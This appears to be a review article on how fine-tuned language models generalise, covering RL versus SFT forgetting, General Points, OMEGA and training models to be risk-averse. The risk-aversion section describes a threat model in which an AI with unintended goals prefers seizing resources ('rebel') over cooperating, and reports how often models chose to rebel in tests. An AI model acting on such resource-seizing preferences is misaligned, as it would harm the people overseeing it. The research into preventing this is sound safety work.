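KL(π₀, π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. The measure is this sum averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large when the fine-tuned model hardly ever gives answers that the starting model often gave.

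The hand J, 4, 2, 8 shows how two equally successful models can differ in this respect. When J counts as 10, the hand has at least two solutions, (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) and 10 × 4 − 2 × 8. For simplicity, we assume that the model knows only these two, and we treat all its wrong answers as a single answer.

| Model | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) | 10 × 4 − 2 × 8 | Wrong answers | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
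| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After reinforcing its own successes | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| After copying only the second formula | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 96% of the time. The model trained by reinforcing its own successes still favours the first formula by three to one, while the model trained by copying almost never uses it now, even though the formula was correct.

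Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens in an idealised case. If answers are either right or wrong, keeping only the model's right answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's current one. They show that repeating this step leads RL to the always-correct model closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a family of models with a convenient mathematical shape, which neural networks do not generally have. It also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π, π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in their experiments.

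For those experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare RL and SFT at equal success on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT, most sharply after training on maths. However, the SFT answers for maths came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for science from GPT-4o, so SFT was also training the model to write like another model.

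The researchers also used a much smaller task, which let them train hundreds of networks. They started with a network that could recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in these networks, regardless of the training method, and for 71% in the language models. The distance between old and new weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small networks, depending on how they measured it.

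Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small task to test the explanation directly. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own answers and used them for SFT. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. These results support the explanation but weaken the claim that the training method decides the outcome, because SFT matched or beat RL when it was trained on suitable answers. Whether RL keeps any advantage over SFT on matched data is a separate question.

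RL also differs from SFT in penalising wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the science questions to see whether the penalty affected forgetting. RL caused little forgetting with or without it. SFT caused more, as did SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. The two algorithms that caused less forgetting both train on-policy, meaning on answers that the current model has just written.

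The link between KL divergence and forgetting may be weaker than these figures suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that models trained with RL move less from their starting point and forget less than those trained with SFT. But across its models, methods and datasets, it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. In some cases a model moved further and forgot less.

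The choice of Qwen models raises a separate doubt about the maths results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that some models have trained on near-copies of benchmark problems, and that this has confounded many early RL studies of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Scores could rise even when the rewards were random. A model that has already seen similar problems may need to change very little to improve on them, which would make RL appear to alter models less than it does.

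Forgetting is also different from the failure in General Points. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL divergence on the training task and forgetting on unrelated tasks, but neither measurement shows what a model does when a familiar prompt contains one new rule. A model close to its starting point can plausibly still read the rule, but these experiments don't test that. The researchers also found the same trade-off under SFT in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and they leave open what happens at frontier scale.

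### The early peak and later fall

Chu and colleagues compared RL and SFT from a single starting checkpoint. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used the same model and the same altered rule in General Points, but tracked performance throughout SFT. At checkpoint 10, the model solved no hands under the altered rule, largely because 80% of its attempts had an illegal format. By checkpoint 30, nearly all the format errors were gone. Success on the altered rule peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140 and then declined, even though the loss on held-out hands with the original rule kept falling.

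In one SFT run, success under the original rule rose from 25% at checkpoint 100 to 76% at checkpoint 1,200, while success under the altered rule fell from 16% to 5%. It is uncertain exactly when success under the altered rule peaked, because the model solved 41 of the 234 test hands (17.5%) at the peak and had already solved 40 at checkpoint 100. The fall to 11 hands (5%) is too large to be noise.

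Jin and colleagues suggest that early on, the model gets better at arithmetic, which raises its score, while it also starts to forget that J, Q and K can be worth 11, 12 and 13. The improvement in arithmetic is likely, but their error counts give little support to the forgetting. The share of attempts with the wrong numbers was 4.3% at checkpoint 50 and 3.8% at checkpoint 140, though it briefly reached 8.0% in between.

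They then started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of hands solved.

| SFT checkpoint | Original rule, before RL | Altered rule, before RL | Altered rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
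| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL improved the altered-rule score from every checkpoint between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it from every other checkpoint tested. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be. The best score after RL, 19.7%, only equals what SFT alone reached at checkpoint 100.

Jin and colleagues reproduce Chu and colleagues' finding that RL beats SFT at the end of training, but they change the original claim considerably, summarising their version as "SFT forgets, RL recovers". Part of the gap is damage from prolonged SFT, and a model whose SFT is stopped early can do as well on the altered rule without any RL. Chu and colleagues' RL run reached 15.0% on text General Points, below the 17.5% that Jin and colleagues reached with SFT alone, though the two sets of runs may not be exactly comparable.

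A developer needs a test with an altered rule to find the early peak, because training loss and results on held-out examples of the original task both keep improving after it. The early peak is also a poor place to stop if the original task matters, because Qwen solved only 20% of the original hands at that point.

RL seems to need a starting model that succeeds some of the time. Chu and colleagues found that RL without SFT failed in every run, because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the program couldn't score. RL also failed to rescue a V-IRL model after extensive SFT had left under 1% of its actions correct under the altered rule. Jin and colleagues estimate that RL works best when the model solves about 40% to 80% of the original problems, which leaves a useful mix of successes and failures. Their Qwen results fit this range only loosely, as RL helped when the model solved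 32% and did harm when it solved 61%.

SFT itself may also be fixable. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength, and Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly rotated the directions. When they stopped SFT from changing the most important directions, success on the altered rule at checkpoint 800 was 11.5% instead of 6.0%, with no loss on the original rule. They call this result preliminary, and at checkpoint 1,200 the benefit was only three percentage points.

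On public benchmarks, the pattern was similar but had no early rise. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning problems with SFT, which lowered its average on six other benchmarks from 55.3% to 51.1%. RL then raised the average to 54.6%, still below its level before any fine-tuning. The early rise in General Points probably occurred because the model needed time to learn an unfamiliar answer format.

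But RL doesn't always preserve more than SFT. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL for 400 steps, without prior SFT, its score fell from 33.9% to 15.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 74.5% to 6.5% on a safety benchmark. SFT lowered these scores only to 32.8% and 70.1%. RL did less harm than SFT on a test of following instructions, which is closer to what a model must do when a rule changes. The score on that test fell from 61.4% to 59.0% after RL and to 52.1% after SFT.

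## The view that a stated principle transfers better than worked examples

The first two views concern training on problems with answers, supplied either by a solver or by the model itself. On a third view, a model adapts better if it is trained on the principle behind the answers. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about risk-averse people, for example, so it can work out what risk aversion implies for an insurance policy as well as for a bet. A thousand solved bets, however, fit many rules besides the intended one, including rules that work only when a bet has a particular layout.

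The most detailed test of this view so far comes from work on risk aversion, which Thornley and MacAskill proposed as a safety measure in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI with goals its developers never intended might get more of what it wants by seizing resources than by cooperating. If it were risk-averse enough, it would prefer a likely, modest payment that people could afford to a small chance of seizing far more. But developers can safely offer only small gambles in training, and the risk aversion has to hold when the stakes are enormous.

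### Constant absolute risk aversion

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function u(x), the value that an agent places on a change x in its wealth. The agent chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the function is

u(x) = −exp(−αx),

where α sets the strength of the aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble:

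CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[exp(−αX)].

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the average of exp(−αX) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The paper doesn't include this calculation for α = 0.001, but the same formula gives about $49.

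A sure $40 is therefore better than the coin flip when α is 0.01 and worse when α is 0.001. The offer is a conflict item. Its amounts and probabilities are task parameters, and α is part of the specification.

The aversion is "constant" because it doesn't depend on how rich the agent already is. Adding the same wealth w to every outcome multiplies every utility by exp(−αw), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. A program can therefore grade a choice from the options alone.

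Utility also never rises above zero. At α = 0.01, a gain of $1,000 already has a utility of −0.00005, so another million dollars adds almost no utility. A coin flip between nothing and some prize is never worth more than about $69 to this agent (−100 × ln 0.5), however large the prize.

### Training on small gambles

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on gambles with prizes of up to $1 million and $10 million, and on what they call astronomical stakes, 98 orders of magnitude above the training gambles. In the tests, a "cooperate" option was best for an agent with α = 0.01, and a "rebel" option had the highest expected payoff.

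They compared several training methods. The SFT data consist of 1,000 demonstrations, each containing reasoning about the CARA utilities followed by the chosen option. Dhoot and colleagues later reused these data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. It minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] ),

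where π₀ is the starting model, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant. The loss falls as the fine-tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the starting model did. In the 600 pairs, the preferred answer reasons with α = 0.01 and the rejected one maximises the expected payoff.

Tie training is SFT with 300 of the 1,000 questions replaced by ones in which two or three options are exactly equally good. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* explains that if two options are equally good but differ in some irrelevant feature, training on the tie reduces the weight the model gives to that feature, even if the developer has never thought of it. The supporting theorems assume that the model's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights, neither of which has to be true of a language model.

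Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in about 2% of the gambles at astronomical stakes. This rose to about 70% after SFT or tie training and 52% after DPO. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives lower figures (65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO), so small differences between the methods probably mean little.

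The low starting point fits a finding by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, that newer models tend to maximise expected payoff. GPT-4.1 valued a coin flip between 20 game tokens and nothing at 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, close to the average payoff of 10. They caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does in more realistic settings.

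Zhang and colleagues consider their result encouraging but too inconsistent for a failsafe, since even the best models still chose to rebel in nearly a third of cases. But the worked examples did transfer substantially, and supporters of the third view have to explain why.

Part of the explanation may be that a gamble with huge stakes is easier than it looks. Dhoot and colleagues print one of the medium-stakes items:

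| Option | Gain | Loss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% chance of $70,000 | about $14,000 |
| b | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% chance of $70,000 | about $679,000 |

With α = 0.01, losing $70,000 outweighs everything else, so option a is right because it makes that loss less likely. A model that always picks the option with the smallest chance of loss would get this item right without using the formula. Smaller gambles near the point of indifference, such as the one offering a sure $40, are a better test of whether the model has learned the intended degree of caution.

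### Distillation from a written description

Dhoot and colleagues started from a written description of the agent they wanted, which they call a constitution. It has eight core statements in the first person, one of which begins "I am risk-averse, not timid". The others include the CARA formula, a default α of 0.01, a commitment to write out the calculation before choosing, and a rule that the caution applies only to the agent's own resources. They wrote twelve versions, which differed in phrasing, in whether they listed sample utilities, and in how many worked gambles they included (zero, two or four).

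A developer could simply put the description in the prompt every time, but the model would stop following it if someone removed it. *Distillation* trains the model to behave as if the description were always there. The teacher and the student start with the same weights, but only the teacher sees the description. The student answers a question, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. For each token, training uses the difference

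r = log π_student − log π_teacher.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, r is 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, r is −0.69, and training makes it more likely. The average of r estimates the KL divergence between student and teacher, so lowering this average trains the student to write like the teacher even when it isn't given the description.

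Dhoot and colleagues trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion weights each, as the students. The training used 960 open-ended questions about 16 areas of life and work, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20% more. None of the questions listed options with numerical probabilities. Each run had 500 steps of 128 answers and changed only a small set of added weights. The researchers compared the students with baselines that used the three recipes of Zhang and colleagues.

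The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate on the original menus, as a percentage averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. "Best description" is the most successful of the twelve students.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Best description, distilled | Same description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 69 | 52 | 47 | 54 | 85 |
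| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 19 | 16 | 43 | 39 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 86 | 87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 47 | 89 | 13 | 91 | 88 |

All four models could follow the description when it was in the prompt, but distillation worked well only for Gemma. The best Gemma-4-31B student cooperated in 21% of cases after 2 million tokens of training, 74% after 8 million and 91% at the end. The best Qwen3.5-9B student peaked at 59% after 1 million tokens and then declined slightly.

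The content of the description clearly affected how Gemma behaved. When Dhoot and colleagues distilled a description of a risk-seeking agent, both Gemma models cooperated in less than 5% of cases. A description of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection left the models much closer to their original behaviour.

### Five changes to the test

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the test in five ways that neither the students nor the baselines had trained on:

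- The choice appears inside a larger piece of work.
- The model acts by calling a software tool.
- Words such as "likely" replace the numerical probabilities.
- The model decides what share of a budget to put into a gamble, with no menu of options.
- The gambles lie close to the point of indifference, and accepting the favourable gamble is correct.

The last of these mainly tests for excessive caution, so the average in the next table covers only the first four. The figures are the percentage of answers that were right for α = 0.01, with 64 to 70 items per column.

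| Model and training | Inside other work | Tool call | Words for odds | Budget | Average of four | Near indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 69 | 73 | 70 | 9 | 55.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SFT | 66 | 63 | 91 | 0 | 54.8 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tie training | 46 | 59 | 77 | 45 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, DPO | 57 | 59 | 20 | 73 | 52.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, description | 86 | 97 | 100 | 75 | 89.5 | 97 |
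| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 26 | 57 | 19 | 11 | 28.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SFT | 57 | 59 | 67 | 0 | 45.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tie training | 57 | 59 | 83 | 0 | 49.6 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DPO | 37 | 79 | 66 | 16 | 49.2 | 92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, description | 97 | 100 | 97 | 86 | 95.0 | 98 |
| Gemma-4-12B, untrained | 51 | 33 | 86 | 19 | 47.2 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-12B, SFT | 90 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 85.0 | 100 |
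| Gemma-4-12B, tie training | 91 | 99 | 98 | 45 | 83.4 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-12B, DPO | 31 | 37 | 86 | 31 | 46.4 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-12B, description | 67 | 90 | 95 | 56 | 77.2 | 59 |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | 70 | 36 | 97 | 8 | 52.6 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, SFT | 66 | 64 | 92 | 30 | 63.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, tie training | 97 | 99 | 91 | 45 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, DPO | 69 | 40 | 92 | 2 | 50.6 | 100 |
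| Gemma-4-31B, description | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75.0 | 0 |

The Qwen results strongly favour the description. The two students average about 90% and 95%, while the baselines average between 46% and 57%. On Gemma, however, the SFT and tie-training baselines both beat the student at 12 billion parameters, and tie training also beats it at 31 billion.

The budget task shows most clearly how the baselines fail. When the menu is removed, they often answer in the template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. Both Qwen models did this after SFT, typically in nine-token answers, although the correct share to gamble was usually around 13%. Similarly, the Sokoban models kept using the old names for the moves. The untrained models usually gambled the whole budget too, so SFT didn't create the wrong answer. SFT apparently taught the Qwen models a risk aversion that they applied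 to menus but not to budgets.

### The missing reasoning in the Qwen baselines

The Qwen baselines may also have done so badly because their demonstrations put the reasoning in a separate thinking channel before the visible answer, and Dhoot and colleagues switched this channel off in the tests. The Gemma demonstrations had the reasoning in the ordinary answer, where the models could still use it. In the budget task, Gemma-4-12B wrote a median of 723 tokens after SFT, compared with nine for the Qwen models.

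So the description scored higher on the two models whose baselines had learned to reason in a channel that was off during the test. The missing channel can't explain every low score, because Qwen3.8-27B wrote long answers to the budget task after DPO and still got only 16% right. But the gap might be much smaller with the channel on.

Written reasoning may also explain an odd result among the students. The best Qwen3.8-27B student averaged 95% on the first four altered tests but only 39% on the original menus. The menus came with an instruction to think briefly, leave out the calculations and return only the label of the chosen option. The altered tests had no such instruction, and this student wrote a median of 2,451 tokens in the budget task. Its description calls for a full written calculation, so the short format may have prevented it from applying what it had learned. The teacher scored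 86% on the menus, so the instruction can't be the only cause. Although the student had learned from a stated principle, its performance still depended heavily on the format.

### Whether the principle made the difference

The students and the baselines differed in much more than whether they learned from a principle. The students trained on their own answers, while the SFT baselines copied given ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting. The students' questions covered many situations and layouts, but the baselines trained on a single kind of menu. Someone who holds the first view would therefore predict the same result on Qwen without appealing to principles. The students also trained on 24 to 31 million tokens of answers, far more than 1,000 demonstrations contain. The reasoning in the demonstrations also used the CARA formula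 explicitly, so they weren't bare examples.

A cleaner comparison would give one teacher the description and another only worked gambles, with the same questions and distillation method for both. Dhoot and colleagues didn't run this experiment, as all twelve versions contain the eight core statements. They did test whether worked gambles help when a model already has the principle, and the gambles mostly didn't help. On Gemma-4-31B, students cooperated in an average of 77% of cases when the description had no worked gambles, 61% when it had two and 68% when it had four. On the Qwen models, the differences were two percentage points or less.

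The phrasing had a more consistent effect. Versions that described what the agent is like ("I am risk-averse") did better on all four models than versions that described what it does in a given situation ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control"). The difference was 23 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B and 4 to 6 on the others. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that the first kind describes the model's character, while the second ties a rule to a situation. Each version had only one training run per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

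The comparison also favours the description because Dhoot and colleagues used the best of twelve versions but ran each baseline only once. They chose each winner by its score on the original menus before running the altered tests, so lucky results on those tests didn't affect the choice. But they ran the altered tests only on the winners, and an average description might do much worse. On the original menus, the twelve Gemma-4-31B students ranged from 45% to 91% and averaged 69%, well below the 89% achieved with tie training.

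None of these tests changed the principle itself. The description tells the model to adopt a different α if its developers specify one, but all the scores assume α = 0.01. The results therefore cover only new formats and larger stakes. It is still unknown whether a student would take the sure $40 at α = 0.01 and the coin flip at α = 0.001.

### Too much caution and other side effects

The best Gemma-4-31B student got all 64 gambles near the point of indifference wrong. The teacher, with the same description in its prompt, got all 64 right. In the budget task, the student put nothing into the gamble, usually answering in two tokens, although its description called for a calculation. The student had learned to be cautious but had lost the qualification that it shouldn't be timid, along with the habit of calculating.

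Such an error can be large. An agent with α = 0.1, which the tests use to represent excessive caution, values the coin flip for $100 at only about $7, so it would take a sure $10 instead. An agent with α = 0.01 would need at least $38 to give up the flip. The overly cautious agent can still score well at astronomical stakes, because refusing every long shot is correct there.

Some apparent failures may show that the student learned the description correctly. In one set of gambles, the money belongs to a user, and the best Gemma-4-31B student chose the option that is right for α = 0.01 in only 26% of cases, compared with 81% after tie training. But the description limits the agent's caution to its own resources, so the student may have learned not to apply that caution to a user's money. The gambles with hours of computing time fit the description better, and there the student scored 81%,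 compared with 54% after tie training.

The description also changed preferences that it does not cover. On questions that offer a smaller reward now or a larger one later, the students chose the immediate reward more often than the untrained models did. The average rose from 55% to 68% on Qwen3.5-9B, from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8-27B, from 25% to 43% on Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% on Gemma-4-31B. Perhaps this is to be expected from a broad principle, since taking less now resembles taking a sure thing, and whatever carries the caution over to new formats could also carry it over to related preferences. Distillation itself accounts for some of the change on Qwen3.8-27B, where the description of the mineral collector raised the average to 53%. That description had almost no effect on the average for the two Gemma models.

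## The view that randomised training does not reach new problem structures

The fourth view is about problems that need a different procedure from the one the model practised, unlike the gambles in the tests of risk aversion, which can all be solved with one calculation whatever their layout or stakes. Its supporters argue that a model trained on thousands of problems drawn from one template learns the procedure for that template and little else. If they are right, drawing the numbers from a wider range won't help. Nor will varying the value of J, because the player still has to do the same kind of search.

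### Harder instances, new combinations and new strategies

In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues test harder instances (the dodecagon after the octagon), new combinations of practised skills, and new strategies, a scheme they adapted from Margaret Boden's research on creativity. For one of the combinations, a model trains on the greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

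x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1, which is easy to see once both polynomials are in factors.

A model needs a new strategy when the practised method fails or becomes too slow to be practical. In training, the model solves cubic equations by testing a short list of fractions that could be roots. The test equation is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational root. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, so x is about 0.196.

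These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. Counting the rectangles in a dodecagon also appears in OMEGA as a new combination, for models that trained on rotated polygons and letter patterns. Whether a problem has a new structure therefore depends on what the model has practised. One of the problems that supposedly need a new strategy is to integrate

(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴).

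A model can solve this integral by noticing that the odd powers cancel, as intended, or by expanding the brackets and integrating term by term, the method it practised in training. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacked a strategy.

### What RL on templates taught

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems at a time, all from the two lowest levels of complexity. On logic puzzles, its success rate rose by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points at the next level up. On geometry problems, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. A version of the model specialised for mathematics gained an average of 51 points at the trained levels and 24 points at higher complexity.

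Training sometimes failed to help even with harder instances of a familiar problem. After training on levels 1 to 4 of the greatest common divisor problems, the model solved 3% at level 5, the same as before training. The larger Sokoban grids and five-card hands in Lin and colleagues' experiments were similarly difficult, although they needed no new procedure.

Training improved success on new combinations of skills much less than on the separate skills. In one setting, it raised success on rotated polygons by nearly 70 points from a base of 13%, and on letter patterns from 6% to 22%. Success on most combined problems rose by only about 6 points, and success on the polynomial divisors did not improve. The effect also depended on which skills were trained. On one set of combined problems, success rose from 30% to 38% after training on the two relevant skills, but fell to 12% after training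 on two others.

On problems meant to need a new strategy, the success rate often stayed at 0%. The one clear gain was 10 points, on variants simple enough for the old method to work, and the model's working showed that it was still using that method.

In one case, RL made the model worse at problems with a new structure. The model practised finding the rank of a matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) by eliminating entries step by step. The test problems asked for the rank of an n × n matrix with 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and 0 elsewhere. Its rows alternate between two patterns, so the rank is 2 for any n above 1. The model solved 70% of these problems before RL and 40% afterwards, while its success rate on ordinary matrices rose by 56 percentage points. Practising elimination seems to have displaced the model's earlier ability to use the pattern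 in the rows.

These figures come from small tests, with 20 to 50 problems per setting for new combinations and new strategies. A drop of 30 points means 6 to 15 problems, which is hard to dismiss, but a gain of 6 points could come from a single problem.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Their success fell from near 100% on the easiest problems to near zero on the hardest. Some of these failures may occur because a model abandons a procedure it knows. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank problems, calculation fell from about 65% of the written reasoning at level 1 to below 40% at level 7, and guesses replaced it. The remaining calculations became more accurate.

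Much stronger models have since replaced those four. There don't seem to be published OMEGA results for the newer models, so it is unclear how far they have improved on the earlier scores.

### Combining skills in sequence

OMEGA deliberately leaves out combinations that a model can solve by applying one skill and then the other. Results are better when the answer to one problem feeds into the next. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of problems joined this way, then tests them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights succeeded on 69% of the chains after this training, compared with 40% after RL on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

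Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL improved models' success in Countdown on problems with more numbers than in training and on formulas arranged in ways that training had not included. Countdown is a close relative of General Points in which the target and the quantity of numbers can change. They classified each formula by the order in which it combines its numbers. In (10 − 4) × (8 / 2), the two brackets are separate subtasks of equal size. In 8 × (5 − 4 / 2), each calculation is the right-hand operand of the next. The models mastered balanced formulas like the first example earliest and continued to do poorly on formulas nested to the right, like the second.

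But the starting model may need some experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five short algebra problems worked well if the model's earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that earlier work had found RL able to teach combination from separate skills alone, so the necessary conditions are still uncertain. Consistent with the algebra result, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

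Developers can therefore apply the first view's remedy to structures as well as rules, by including some combinations in training. This weakens the fourth view's claim about combinations, but it doesn't help with a strategy the developers haven't thought of.

### Models trained from scratch

Zhao and colleagues, who proved the bound on expected loss, draw the most sweeping conclusion, that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their main evidence comes from models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on strings of letters.

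One operation, F1, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each prompt contains a string and two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. For APPL with F1 followed by F2, the right output is NCCY and then CCYN.

The models solved every problem when the pair of operations had appeared in training. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they solved 0.01% of problems with the fourth. They solved none when an operation had been missing from training.

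That last result was inevitable, because the prompt doesn't describe what F2 does and a model that has seen only F1 can't know. The failure on the fourth pair is more informative. When that pair was F2 followed by F2, the models always wrote the right intermediate string but almost never the right answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models were following the most similar pair from training, in which F1 always came after an initial F2.

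Another test resembles an old-rule score. Zhao and colleagues trained models only to apply F1, which changes the letters, followed by F2, which shifts their positions. They then asked for F2 followed by F1. Both orders give the same final string because the two operations don't interfere with each other. The models got every final string right and every intermediate string wrong, as they would if they had kept to the trained order.

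Changing the length caused similar errors. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt. These tests are harder to interpret because deleting a letter from APPL leaves APL, which is a new problem with a new length.

They also derive a formula in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new letters, operations and combinations in a problem. But they derive it by assuming that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one, which already implies an exponential fall.

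The failures were also easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues added examples of the unseen operations to the SFT data, about 15 in every 100,000, and the models quickly learned to handle them.

Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B were fine-tuned on the same kinds of string to test whether pretraining makes a difference, and they showed similar trends. The small size of the other models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But F1 and F2 are arbitrary labels, and the pretrained models answered at random before fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining gave them little help. In General Points, by contrast, the prompt gives the new value of J in ordinary English. The letter-string experiments can't show how well a pretrained model follows a new rule that it can read.

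### Knights and knaves

Earlier research on logic puzzles found more mixed results for pretrained models. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A claims that both A and B are knaves, and B claims that A is a knave. A knight couldn't make A's claim, so A is a knave. The claim is therefore false, so B is a knight. If A instead claims that at least one of them is a knave, the roles switch, and A is a knight and B is a knave.

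In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, with a separate run for each number of people from two to eight. Most runs used 1,000 puzzles. The models learned many of the training puzzles almost perfectly but often failed to solve them when one statement changed.

Xie and colleagues measured this as the share of training puzzles that a model solved in their original form but not consistently after a small change. If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves only 40 of those after the change, the score is 0.5. Scores on the puzzles with eight people were around 0.5. Changes to the logic reduced performance more than most changes to the wording.

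The exception was a prompt in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, where accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. Another possible explanation is that models ignore whatever never varied in training, since the usual definition was the same in all the training puzzles.

Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved success on puzzles with other numbers, even when the training examples contained only answers. The gains were larger on puzzles with up to six people. As training went on, the models memorised more puzzles but also developed a more general ability, becoming more consistent on the ones they solved.

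The scores of models without fine-tuning were a poor guide to how well later systems would solve the puzzles. The best of the 17 models that Xie and colleagues tested solved 11% of the puzzles with eight people. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 86%.

### From fictional people to real questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that practice on invented facts substantially improved models' performance on multi-hop questions about the real world. A multi-hop question requires the model to combine facts from several places, for example to find a birdwatcher's friend and then the friend's nephew. If randomised training taught only the procedure for its own template, this practice should have done little for real-world questions.

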